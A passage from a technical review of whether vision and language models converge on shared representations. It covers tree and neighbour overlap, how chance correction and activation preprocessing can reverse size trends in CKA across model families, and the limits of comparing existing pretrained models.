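Shi and colleagues also examined the spanning trees. Every tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, because if that link were missing, swapping it for one of the input's other links would make the tree shorter. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the two models' trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly a local measure, which largely explains why it correlates closely with neighbour overlap.

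The remaining links join separate clusters, so they are better evidence about global structure. Nearly all pairs of models shared more of these links than expected by chance. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement increases with model size, and the conclusion drawn by You and colleagues depends on that increase.

### Opposite trends from the same models

Correcting for chance can remove or even reverse a trend. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models.

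| Language models | Sizes (billions of weights) | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The cause is the threshold c, which depends mainly on the layer with the highest chance score. This layer effectively uses the most dimensions, but it may not be the one that agrees best with the vision model. Suppose a small model has a highest CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10. Its corrected score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. If a larger model has a highest CKA of 0.44 and a threshold of 0.20, its corrected score is 0.24/0.80, or 0.30. The larger model scores higher before the correction but lower after it.

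Choosing a layer in advance avoids the search for the maximum. When this was done with Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families, at the middle layer and at the last. This weakens Gröger and colleagues' case against global convergence, but does not establish convergence. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. Correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum also gave a negative trend for LLaMA-1, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction, so the order of the two steps is not the whole explanation.

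Preprocessing can reverse a trend too, even for neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large activations before scaling each vector to length 1. With this step, the middle layer of larger BLOOMZ models agreed more with vision models, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without cutting off large activations, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92.

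This is probably because transformers have a few coordinates with extremely large values. Suppose three captions have the representations (50, 3, 0), (20, 3, 0) and (50, 0, 3). After scaling to length 1, the first is at distance 0.089 from the second and 0.085 from the third, so the third is its nearest neighbour. Limiting every value to 5 before scaling makes the first two identical and leaves the third far away. If such coordinates dominate more in larger models, scaling alone could hide growing agreement in the other coordinates. It is not obvious whether the values should be limited, because the large ones are also part of what the model computes.

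### Limits of comparing existing models

DINOv2 and CLIP's image network agree despite having different losses, which is evidence that the loss alone does not determine which abstractions a network learns. However, both learned from large collections of photographs, which may explain some of the agreement. It is much harder to explain why some pairs of models agree more than others. CLIP, for example, might resemble language models because of its contrastive loss, its training on captions, or the particular photographs in its training data.

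The trends with size have the same problem. Within a family of language models, depth and width usually grow together, and all the models learn to predict text, so comparing them cannot show how a different loss would have changed the results. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often aim for human-like performance and prefer designs that suit existing hardware. Released models may be alike partly because researchers chose similar goals and designs.

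Isolating the effect of the objective requires new training runs, as in Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-5m experiment. Its InfoNCE and spectral networks disagreed even on nearest neighbours. This is consistent with the agreement between pretrained models because the CIFAR-5m experiment required the overlap to fall within a tolerance fixed in advance, while the studies of pretrained models looked for overlap above chance, and a score of 0.16 met that standard.

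Similar distances also do not prove that two models share a concept. If every cow in the test set stands on grass, a model that groups photographs by animal and one that groups them by background could have identical nearest neighbours. Two models may also share a concept despite having different distances, because the feature they share may take up little of either representation. To check for a shared concept, researchers would have to test the models on images where the animal and the grass appear separately, or shift the models' representations as Lampinen and colleagues did.
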